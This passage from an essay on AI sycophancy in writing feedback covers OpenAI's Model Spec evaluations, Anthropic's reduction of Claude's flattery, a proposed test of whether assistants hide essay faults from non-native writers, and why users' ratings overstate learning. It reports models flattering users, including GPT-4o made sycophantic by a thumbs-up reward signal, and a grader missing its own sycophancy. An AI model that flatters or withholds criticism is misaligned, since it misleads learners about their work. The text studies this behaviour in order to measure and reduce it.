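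Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *Model Spec* already prohibited sycophancy in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI now tests compliance across the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations that cover 225 specific points in the rules. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

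Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test covers each rule thinly, uses simple requests and weights every rule equally. The grading model also got the highest score. The researchers gave it written criteria that people had checked, which should limit bias towards its own answers, but Kasneci and Kasneci found that GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own sycophantic replies. An overall score also can't show how often a model flatters a learner about her essay.

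Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic identified ways users had pushed Claude into agreement, such as attacking its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It invented scenarios with the same patterns, had the model answer each one twice, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the constitution. The rate of flattery in relationship advice fell by half between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to *Anthropic Reduces Claude's Flattery in Relationship Advice* (2026).

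Developers could train writing feedback in a similar way, with scenarios in which a student insists that a friend liked the essay's ending. But they would need essays with faults that people had already identified. Otherwise, the copy of the model that grades the feedback may miss the same contradiction in an essay as the copy that wrote the feedback.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also introduced learning modes in 2025, which guide students with questions instead of just giving answers. The principle goes back to the first version of OpenAI's rules. *Introducing the Model Spec* describes a maths tutor that a developer sets up for a ninth-grader, who can't override the developer's instructions. A school could use the same arrangement to stop an assistant from writing pupils' essays, though pupils could still use an ordinary chatbot at home.

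### Testing feedback with the same essay

Developers can test whether an assistant is fair to non-native speakers by giving it the same essay each time and changing only the information about the writer. Psychologists have tested people in much the same way. In *Constructive feedback in cross-race interactions*, White college students commented on a weak admissions essay supposedly written by either a White or a Black high-school student.

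To test an assistant, teachers would first agree on the serious faults in a set of essays. The developer would submit each essay several times, because answers vary, with requests that differ in one respect:

- The request contains no information about the writer.
- The writer mentions that English is her first language.
- She mentions that her first language is Korean.
- She mentions something irrelevant, such as the town she lives in.
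- She gives no information about herself, but makes the same request in halting English.

The comparison includes an irrelevant detail because one model in the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues did worse with almost any biography. The halting request must contain the same information as the fluent one. Otherwise, the assistant may give a worse answer because it has less information about what the user wants.

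People who can't see the requests then record which faults each set of comments names. For any two versions of the request,

withholding gap = share of faults named for one writer − share of faults named for the other

Suppose 100 essays each contain one serious fault in the argument. If the assistant points out 80 of these faults when the writer is a native speaker and 65 when she is Korean, the gap is 15 percentage points. Unlike the word counts by Tan and colleagues, this measure shows how many faults the assistant left out.

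Assistants can treat writers fairly without giving them identical comments. The Korean writer may need simpler wording or an explanation of articles, and the assistant can provide both as long as it also tells her about the contradiction. An assistant that names only 10 faults for everyone would have a gap of zero, so developers need to report the share of faults named for each group as well as the difference between groups.

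### Measuring more than approval

Users' approval is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be a poor guide to how much they learn. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) gives effect sizes for the German trial by Meyer and colleagues. Students rated the AI comments as far more useful than a general instruction to revise (*d* = 1.19). Their revisions were only slightly better (*d* = 0.19), and their advantage on a new essay was smaller and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.13). The comments may still have been useful, since useful comments don't always produce a measurable gain after one session. But a company that relied on the students' ratings would have greatly overestimated how much they had learned.

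A developer would need at least five other measures:

- How many of the serious faults in an essay the assistant names, and how many of its criticisms are false.
- Whether the learner can state the main problem afterwards, in whichever language she finds easier.
- How closely the mark she expects matches the mark from an examiner who hasn't seen the feedback. If she expected 6 out of 10 beforehand and 8 afterwards, and the essay deserves 6, the feedback has misled her.
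- Whether a rewritten text still means what she intended, according to her.
- How well she writes on a new topic several weeks later without an assistant.

A developer can run the first of these tests on every new model before release, since it requires only a set of marked essays. The others require real learners, who must come back for the last one. That last test matters only for users who want to learn, so an assistant that the chemist uses to polish papers shouldn't be marked down for her unaided writing.

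Developers should also report the results separately by proficiency and first language. Most learners in a convenience sample of university students would read English well, so the sample's average could look excellent even if every A2 learner had misunderstood the main criticism.
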